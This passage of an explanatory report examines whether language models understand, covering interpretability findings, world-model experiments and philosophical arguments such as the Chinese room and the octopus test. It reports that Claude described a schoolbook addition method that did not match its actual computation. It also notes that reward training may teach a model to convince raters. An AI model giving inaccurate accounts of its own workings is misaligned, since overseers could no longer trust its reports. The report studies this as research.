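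To find out what a large model represents, researchers look for features, which are directions in its internal activity that respond to one property or entity. A layer seems to hold many more features than it has neurons, because the directions can overlap slightly. The overlap causes some interference, but this is limited because few features are active at once. By a standard bound, 100 dimensions have room for at most 113 directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another, not the 100,000 in an estimate that Beckmann and Queloz repeat. Allowing more overlap makes room for many more directions. With angles of 80 to 100 degrees, a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for trillions.

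Researchers separate the overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity using only a few features at a time from a very large set. In 2024, a team at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions that did not name it. It responded strongly only to that bridge, and weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

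The team then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude steered conversations on any subject towards the bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its towers and cables. Without the change, it said it was an AI with no physical form.

Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that Claude uses the feature, rather than merely containing something that correlates with the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. But it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range in which Claude usually runs, so it doesn't show how Claude normally uses the feature. It would be more informative to turn the feature off while Claude answers an ordinary question about the bridge, and see whether it still answers other questions correctly.

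It is also not entirely clear what counts as one feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how researchers set it up, so a single feature in one analysis may split into several in another. They argue that there may be no single correct list of features, just as biologists can study either an organ or its cells. They also note that people use "feature" both for the direction inside the model and for the thing it responds to. Finding a direction doesn't settle whether it represents the bridge or the ways people write about it, which is part of the debate over grounding.

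### Two routes to one sum

Finding features doesn't show how a model combines them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable imitation of the network, used it to work out how features influenced one another, and checked their explanation by changing features in the original network.

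Claude added the two numbers by two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum. The other worked out its last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Neither route is enough alone, but together they can determine the sum. If the first narrows it to the ten numbers from 88 to 97 and the second shows that it ends in 5, it must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their analysis showed no sign of this. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, because predicting the answers to sums reduced its loss. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it does.

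The last-digit feature also appeared when Claude hadn't been asked for a sum. In one case, Claude was predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number, which requires adding the volume number to the year before the first volume. This suggests that Claude has a reusable method rather than a stored answer to "36 + 59". But the method is less uniform than the circular one in the small network that learned modular addition, where all the parts use the same kind of calculation.

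### Directions through an impossible city

The Othello network passed tests that examined one position at a time. A model can pass such tests without forming a consistent representation of the whole, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. Some learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others from random routes.

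The models almost always gave legal turns, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal activity, so by the usual standards they seemed to have learned the map. Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests that a model with a consistent map should pass. The first checked whether the model accepted the same directions to a given destination after two routes that lead to the same intersection. The second checked whether it distinguished the directions possible after routes that lead to different intersections.

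The model trained on shortest routes passed the first check about 10% of the time. The model trained on random routes did best, passing it about half the time. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map contained streets that don't exist, some running at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

This mattered when Vafa and colleagues forced the models to take detours. With a random detour at about 1% of turns, the shortest-route model completed only about two-thirds of its journeys, down from nearly all. The random-route model did much better. Its training data included unusual routes through unusual parts of the city, while the shortest routes seldom included a recovery from a wrong turn.

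For Othello, a model trained on random games passed the same checks, but one trained on games by human experts did not. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that their network made illegal moves 5.17% of the time when they trained it on championship games. They had far fewer of those games, about 140,000 including those set aside for testing, and experts avoid many legal moves because they are bad. Whether a network learns a consistent board therefore depends partly on how much of the game its training data cover.

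### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Kepler described the paths of the planets before Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' later positions almost perfectly.

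The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program instead found a different complicated formula for each sample of solar systems. None had any physical meaning, and some left out the distance. The same search did recover Newton's law from predictions based on the true masses and positions.

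Part of this failure is unsurprising, because a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. A network can therefore predict the path very well without any information about its mass, which the formula for force requires. That doesn't explain why a formula would leave out distance, because distances can be worked out from the positions the network predicted so well. The network seems to have relied on other regularities in the orbits when it learned the new task.

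The result is evidence that this network lacks a general model of gravity. It may still have a model of the orbits, because Kepler also predicted paths without a law of force. The network had also never had to calculate a force before the researchers asked for one.

### The same picture with different insides

Two networks can give the same output but have very different internal structures. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it for every point produces the whole picture.

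Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site made slightly altered versions of them. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network in the conventional way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked almost identical. They then changed one parameter at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, a single change could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes, while the rest still looked like a skull. In the conventional network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

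Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's structure "fractured" because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should be independent. They hypothesise that large models often have this problem, and that it may make them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things. The evidence is indirect. Drawing a single skull does not require a network to learn that mouths open, whereas a large image generator trains on many faces with open and closed mouths. Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding is related, but he bases it on how networks generalise across a whole domain.

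### Whether different models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that different networks are becoming more alike in how they organise the same material, because they all learn from data produced by the same world. If each network had its own haphazard structure, we would expect them to organise that material differently.

Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to compare models trained on images with models trained on text. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures. For each one, we list the ten other pictures that the image model places nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model places nearest to its caption, then count how many of those captions belong to the listed pictures. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or about 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would produce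 about 0.1 matches out of ten, so the models clearly share something, but most of their neighbours differ.

Later tests of whether models' representations converge have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns to translate between the numerical codes different models give to texts, without being told which codes belong to the same text. In the best cases, the translated codes were very close to the correct ones, which would be impossible if the codes had no common structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks' representations are not really similar. Correcting for this removed most of the overall convergence, although models still tended to place the same items near each other.

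Even real convergence wouldn't show that models are approaching the truth. People write captions after looking at the pictures, and many models train on overlapping parts of the web, so the models could agree because their data came from the same people with the same habits. A shared design can also make networks agree, as it may have done for the two generators that produced the same new face. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need models with different designs and independent data, and would need to check what the models agree on against the world.

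### What a world model would have to be

In this report, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors how the parts of some domain depend on one another. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is not a world model by itself, because it represents a single thing. It could be part of one if changing it altered Claude's answers about related things, such as which city a driver reaches by crossing the bridge, but not its answers about unrelated things.

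Anyone who says a network has a world model should therefore specify the domain and dependencies they mean. In Othello, the dependencies link the moves so far to the discs on the board, and the discs to the legal moves. The network trained on random games has an internal structure that matches both dependencies, even for positions that can't occur in a game, which is good evidence that it has a world model of the board. This isn't evidence that the network represents what a disc is or what winning means, since predicting random moves requires neither.

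The Manhattan models had learned many local connections between streets, which is why their turns were legal. But they had not joined these connections into one consistent map, so the findings are evidence against a world model of the whole street network. To have one, a model would have to treat different routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. A probe can't establish this even if it identifies the corner correctly, because the model may use that information differently after each route.

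The structure should only have to be consistent enough for the purposes we have in mind, though. People who find their way around a city easily often draw maps with missing streets and wrong angles, and we still accept that they have a mental map. The shortest-route model was good enough to direct a taxi that never missed a turn, but a driver who meets a closed road needs to know how the surrounding streets connect.

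## Arguments that extracting patterns can never be understanding

There are several well-known arguments that learning patterns from data can never amount to understanding. If one of them is right, experiments on Othello boards and street maps can't help to show that a model understands anything. We wouldn't need to examine any particular model, because even a perfect one would lack something essential to understanding.

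### The Chinese room

The most famous of these arguments is decades older than today's language models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, considered a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this wasn't stated in the story, because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

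Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he couldn't read. He followed rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he received, and the rules identified the symbols only by their shapes. He didn't know that the people outside called one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he handed out answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese.

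The argument has three steps:

1. A computer program works only on the form of symbols, such as their shapes and order (their syntax).
2. A person could follow any such program without knowing what the symbols mean (their semantics).
3. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay on the argument, accepts that programs in 1980 worked only on form but denies that language models do. A model learns a long list of numbers for each word. If there were only two numbers, for how deadly and how fast an animal is, "rattlesnake" might be (8, 3) and "tiger" (10, 10). With thousands of numbers, words with similar meanings get similar lists, so the lists capture something about meaning. But the rules in the room could include the same lists, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and the man could follow these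 instructions without knowing that one of the lists stood for tigers. The objection is a reason not to picture the rules as a book of stock replies, but it doesn't refute the claim that someone could follow them without understanding.

According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system might. That system includes the man, the rules, his notes and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

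John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that the memorised process might understand Chinese even if the man carrying it out did not. He compared them to Jekyll and Hyde, who share a body. Similarly, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console and plays games that the laptop's other software can't. Something can be true of one process in a machine, or in a head, without being true of the others.

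This shows only that the memorised process could understand, not that it does. Searle objected that his critics' only reason to think it does was its good answers, and whether good answers prove understanding was the point in dispute. He thought that, by the same reasoning, a stomach might understand something, because we can describe digestion as processing information. This is a fair reply to someone who has seen only the answers, but someone who has examined the rules might have a better reason, one that doesn't apply to a stomach. For example, they might find that one part of the calculation kept track of what each customer in the restaurant had eaten, and that changing that part changed the answers to match, as happened with the discs in the Othello network.

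Our intuitions about the man are also less reliable for a modern model, because a man with a book of rules is very different from the process we are supposed to judge. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, the man would need about 500 years for each token. This doesn't refute the argument, since speed alone doesn't create understanding.

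Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room controls the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still can't tell what any of them mean. Nonzero argues that models which accept pictures have overcome this problem, since a chatbot can look at an apple through a phone's camera, name it and suggest desserts. But accepting pictures doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the picture reaches the model as more numbers, just as the camera's signals reach the man as more symbols. However, Searle's reply again relies on what the man doesn't know, so McCarthy's objection applies to it too.

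Searle denied only that anything could think just by running the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often assume. He said that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that a machine made of other materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he applied his conclusion even to a program that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which he compared to a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. His argument, if it succeeds, therefore applies to every program, whatever it has learned, and not just to those that extract patterns.

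Searle left open which causal powers understanding requires, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry. A computer simulating photosynthesis makes no sugar, but one simulating an adding machine does add. The question is whether understanding is more like making sugar or more like adding. The Chinese room illustrates the first view vividly but gives people who hold the second little reason to abandon it.

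### A machine that looks up every answer

A simpler imaginary machine shows why good answers are not enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks were all sensible. They might model that side's replies on somebody's Aunt Bertha. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far.

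The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that being able to hold a sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters.

No real language model could be this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, so an estimate more generous to the machine counts only sensible sentences. Block discusses a figure of 10^15 for 20-word sentences, which he admits is arbitrary. If the machine stores one reply to each thing a person might say, the number of replies grows as follows.

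| What the person can say | Replies to store |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 10^15 |
| Two sentences, with a reply after each | about 10^30 |
| 50 sentences, for about an hour | about 10^750 |

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store about 3.6 × 10^12 bits. That is less than a hundredth of a bit for each possible opening sentence, so the model couldn't store even a first reply to each.

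The calculation rules out a complete table, but not smaller ones. The network that learned modular addition could easily have stored every sum, and researchers had to look inside it to find that it had learned a method instead. A model that has memorised a novel also works much like a lookup table when it recites the text. A sceptic could suggest that models find the most similar stored case and adjust it, which takes far less space than a complete table. This is a different hypothesis that researchers have to test on each task. It seems to fit the video generators that copied motion from the closest training video, but not the modular addition network, which adds numbers on a circle.

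Block accepted that his machine might be impossible to build. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If some AI researchers responded by requiring that an intelligent system avoid storing such a rapidly growing number of possibilities, they would concede his point, because that requirement concerns what happens inside the system.

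In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. He would be right if some kind of conversation always exposed the machine. It couldn't discuss today's news, for instance, but as Block had noted, neither could an intelligent Robinson Crusoe. If the machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, it's hard to see what in the conversation would show that it lacks intelligence.

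Block's argument therefore still shows that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system understands. But it doesn't imply that a system must work like a human brain to understand. Block imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one of many ways of producing sensible replies.

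He also described a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill of his own. A model that recites a famous novel echoes the author in much the same way. But it's much less natural to call a proof an echo when nobody had proved the result before.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It can use the signal for "coconut" in the right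 places, but it has never connected that signal with coconuts.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Knowing what an expression means involves connecting it with something outside language, such as a speaker's intention or a coconut.
2. A model trained only on text receives expressions and nothing else.
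3. Expressions alone don't reveal what they are connected with.
4. A model trained only on text therefore can't learn what expressions mean.

They also predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for example if a castaway asked for help building a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The prediction looks wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if the castaways never noticed the change, we might still feel that the octopus meant nothing by "coconut".

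*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others, gave this view its slogan. "Stochastic" means random, and a stochastic parrot combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The paper said that a language model writes without representing the world or what its reader is thinking, and gave as a reason that nothing in its training data involved communicating with another person.

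This reason concerns only the data, so it doesn't settle what the model learned from them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that a network could learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. Training on human rankings also encourages this, since a model that tracks what readers want will score better. A network trained on lists of Othello moves learned to represent the board, even though the lists don't contain one. This doesn't show that language models represent their readers' thoughts, but it does show that we can't rule it out from the kind of training data alone.

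### Meaning as a role among other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning largely comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, and doesn't have to involve a connection with things outside language. This account works well for words like "unicorn". There are no unicorns to connect the word with, but we understand it because we know that unicorns resemble horses, have one horn and don't exist. A model could learn all of this from text.

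Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that relations among words may be enough for "and", "but" and "therefore", which don't refer to things. They doubt this is true of most other words, because many different networks of relations are equally consistent, and something has to determine which one fits our world. If we swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, a model trained on the altered books would learn the same structure with the two labels exchanged. Nothing in the books would determine which label went with which side of the body.

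Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment shows the same gap. Their language model had learned how colours are arranged, but the examples in the prompt determined which code went with which name. Still, someone who knows the arrangement knows a lot about colours, and it would be odd to say that this has nothing to do with meaning. Piantadosi and Hill's argument refutes the claim that text teaches nothing about meaning, but it is less convincing as an account of everything that words mean.

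*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to connect the two sides by suggesting that if language models are grounded at all, it is because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in how words relate to one another. Training could turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. One trace Coelho Mollo and Millière note is that we tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". They also describe research in which language models predicted the coordinates of cities and which countries share a border better than chance. So the arrangement of words reveals something about the world, contrary to a strict reading of the octopus argument.

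### Referring to things through other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen raise a different objection in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drawing on the philosophy of language of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this view, a word refers to something partly because of its history. We can talk about Aristotle because people who knew him used his name, others learned it from them, and the name eventually reached us. We can refer to him without having met him, and even if much of what we believe about him is false.

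Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A model that writes "Churchill" differs from the ant because it learned the name from texts by people who knew him or had read about him. Even the octopus's signals came from castaways who had seen coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is good reason to believe that language models' words can refer. If they're right, it's misleading to say that a model receives only expressions, because those expressions already belong to a language people use to talk about the world.

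A history of use can't be enough for a word to refer, though. A photocopier can reproduce the name "Churchill", but we wouldn't say it refers to him. A speaker has to take up the word and use it appropriately, and people can disagree about whether a model does. Referring also requires very little understanding. Someone who has heard of enriched uranium once, and thinks it is a kind of fertiliser, can still ask a question about it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have answered the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but a model could still refer to coconuts without understanding much about them.

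### Grounding, pictures and rewards

The grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to be about things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière found that researchers use "grounding" to mean at least five different things.

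| Kind of grounding | What the word "dog" is connected with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that the grounding problem is about reference. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which does not explain how any of them came to be about things in the world, such as dogs.

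This also applies to models trained on pictures. Suppose scientists recorded everything millions of people saw, heard and did from birth, and trained a model to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the pull of a lead. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue recordings of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They accept that such recordings would carry far more information about the world than text. For instance, pictures could settle which side "left" refers to, while text alone leaves that open.

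They think reference requires two other things. An internal state must carry information about something because of a causal connection with it, and the state must have a function, so that it can be wrong. These conditions resemble Harding's tests for a representation. For a language model, the people who wrote its training data supply the causal connection. A function is harder to find, because a base model's function seems to be predicting tokens, and it does that well even when it predicts a common falsehood.

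Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training by reward can supply the missing function. Developers often ask the people who rank a model's responses to prefer true ones. Whether a response is true depends on the world, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as an animal that flees from many harmless shadows still has a system for detecting predators.

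However, an animal's survival depends on whether there is a predator, while a model's reward depends on what the person ranking the responses believes. If that person doesn't know the melting point of a rare compound and doesn't look it up, training will reward a figure that sounds right. In such cases we could just as well say that the model's function is to convince people. The argument works better when people know the answer or check it, and best when the checks are automatic, because whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But automatic checks mostly concern mathematics and programs, so they do little to connect a model with dogs or coconuts.

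Tools can also connect a system directly to the world. A chatbot that searches the web mostly receives more text, but one that reads a thermometer receives a number that depends on the current temperature. If its answer changes when the room gets warmer, the room has a direct causal connection to the answer. This connection belongs to the whole deployed system, not to the model alone. The octopus argument was about systems that learn only from text, so it doesn't directly apply to a system with cameras, thermometers and rewards for correct answers. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that go beyond text.

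Bender has nevertheless kept her view of chatbots. In a 2023 essay, she asked readers to imagine being locked in the national library of Thailand with no pictures or translations, and argued that they could never learn Thai that way. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that readers supply the meaning.

The library is a less clear case than it seems. Researchers have matched different models' numerical codes for texts without any examples of which codes belong together. With enough time and computing power, an English speaker in the library might match Thai to English in a similar way. But this would work only because she already understood English, and Bender can reply that a new model has no first language. Bender's most defensible claim is that a model may not intend to tell anyone anything, even if its words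 refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly leave open whether models have such an intention. Whether understanding requires one depends on what we think understanding is.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people reject these replies by arguing that a language model only predicts the next word, so it can't understand anything. This assumes that a network rewarded only for predicting words can't learn to do anything else. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein also reject the parrot argument.

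The network that learned to add shows what is wrong with the inference, because it reduced the same loss first by memorising sums and later by calculating them. The loss measured how good its answers were but didn't determine how it found them. Similarly, natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains because they helped animals reproduce, but we can't work out how an eye functions from that fact.

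Predicting the next word can also require almost any ability. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model may complete either from memory, but nothing about next-word prediction prevents it from learning to calculate or reason. "Next-word prediction" is also an outdated description of how developers train chatbots, because after training by reward, a model's probabilities no longer estimate how a typical text would continue.

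According to Grzankowski and colleagues, "it only predicts the next word" can replace an explanation in terms of understanding only if the two explanations are incompatible and the one about prediction is better. They doubt that it usually meets either condition. Explaining why someone reached for an umbrella by describing her neurons doesn't make it false that she thought it would rain. The explanation about prediction is also uninformative because it fits whatever the model writes. If a model can keep track of what characters in a story believe, however, we expect it to cope with new stories, and we can test this.

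They make an exception for reports of conscious experience. People describe their feelings in the training data, so a model could learn to write such descriptions without feeling anything. In this case, learning from training data is an alternative explanation to the model having feelings, and a simpler one.

A sceptic can extend this exception. The people who wrote the training data understood what they were writing about, so the data contain the products of understanding on almost every subject. A model that imitates these products will appear to understand whether or not it does. The training text is then like the grandmasters' moves, and the model is like Jones. This is the best version of the sceptical argument, because the sceptic accepts that training doesn't fix the mechanism and denies only that fluent text is good evidence for one mechanism over another.

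Claude's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 supports this, because the account echoed explanations from people who understood addition. But Claude had added the numbers correctly by a method of its own, so a model can imitate one kind of understanding while having an ability of another kind.

Language models' answers to a well-known riddle provide further evidence. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer even in a version where the mother had died in the crash. The models seem to have matched this version to the familiar one.

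People make similar mistakes, though. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Few would conclude that they don't understand the question. A failure may also have a cause unrelated to understanding. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters.

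The sceptic can fairly ask for evidence for each explanation, because explaining away every failure makes the claim of understanding impossible to test. We can easily check the explanation for "strawberry" by giving the model the letters separately. For the surgeon, we could ask the model to list who was in the car before it answers. If it then answers correctly, it was able to use the information but had relied on the familiar riddle. If it lists the mother among the dead and still answers that she is the surgeon, the explanation that it overlooked who was in the car fails.

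## What different accounts of understanding require

Philosophers developed most of their accounts of understanding with people in mind. They usually begin by separating understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that you can know that it is raining just by opening your eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand the weather, you also have to see how facts about it are connected. Philosophers disagree about what "seeing" a connection involves, so a machine may understand according to one account but not another, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

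### Being able to use an explanation

On ability accounts, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. The philosopher Alison Hills (2016) thinks that understanding why something is so requires "cognitive control" over the relation between a conclusion and the reason for it. Someone with this control can explain the relation, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose a friend tells you that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. You could believe this and repeat it with only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. If you understood it, and learned that a charity gave its money to the rich, you would see that the reason no longer applied.

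Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, similarly requires scientists to be able to use a theory to explain things. A physicist who understands the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can tell without calculating that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can recite the theory but can't work this out does not understand gases.

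Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that needing these abilities doesn't distinguish understanding from knowledge. Even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to tell when it changes. If they are right, understanding may just be a richer kind of knowledge, but a model would still need to do more than repeat explanations.

The hardest case for an ability account is Block's machine, which looks up all its replies. If someone asks it about charity, it can explain the reason for a conclusion and apply that reason to new examples, because its programmers wrote those replies too. If the ability is only to give the right replies, the machine understands. A defender of the account could say that the machine has no control over the relation between the reason and the conclusion, because it only retrieves sentences about them. This is a sensible defence, but anyone who makes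 it accepts Block's point that behaviour isn't enough for understanding.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Researchers can test whether real models that can state an idea can also use it. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake fronts built to look like real settlements.

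The paper starts from the reason we trust exams. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Suppose that everyone who gets haikus wrong thinks they have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. One question about the definition would then be enough to find out who understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. More exactly, let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of examples S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

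f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*,

and no smaller set would do. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere else. In that case, an exam that works for people doesn't work for the model.

To see how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often they failed on concepts they had defined correctly.

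| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the models' error rate. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would stand for guessing, since a model that guessed would classify half the examples correctly. The models were right about 72% of the time, which is poor for someone who knows the definition but far better than chance.

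A second experiment tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On the same doubled scale, the average inconsistency was 0.22, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.03. In a third experiment, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but rejected that answer when grading it. The average score was 0.62, meaning the grade was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time.

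These results show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. They are less convincing as evidence that the models fail in ways no human would. The researchers did not measure how people did on the same tasks, but argued from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is plausible for the rhymes, but the psychology examples included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts judged whether each post showed a particular bias. A person could know what the sunk cost fallacy is and still disagree with the experts about some posts.

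Reciting a definition doesn't always show understanding, even in people. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) describes a biology student who memorises the definition of "effective population" but can't use it in her problem sets. Biologists use this number to correct models that assume animals mate at random. For example, a herd with 10 breeding males and 90 females becomes inbred about as fast as a randomly mating herd of 36 with equal numbers of each sex, since 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36.

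Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and added to the keystone some questions about using the concept, which helped only modestly. But they then required a model to answer ten further questions correctly to count as understanding a concept, and a model that was right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The two consistency tests also may not measure the same thing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least consistent models on the first test but among the three best on the second. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates don't measure how well the leading models of 2026 use concepts.

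On an ability account, these models had partial understanding. A model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has some of the ability, and Hills and de Regt can both allow that people have such abilities to different degrees. The word "potemkin" overstates the results, because it suggests that a model's correct definition has no understanding behind it.

### Grasping how things are connected

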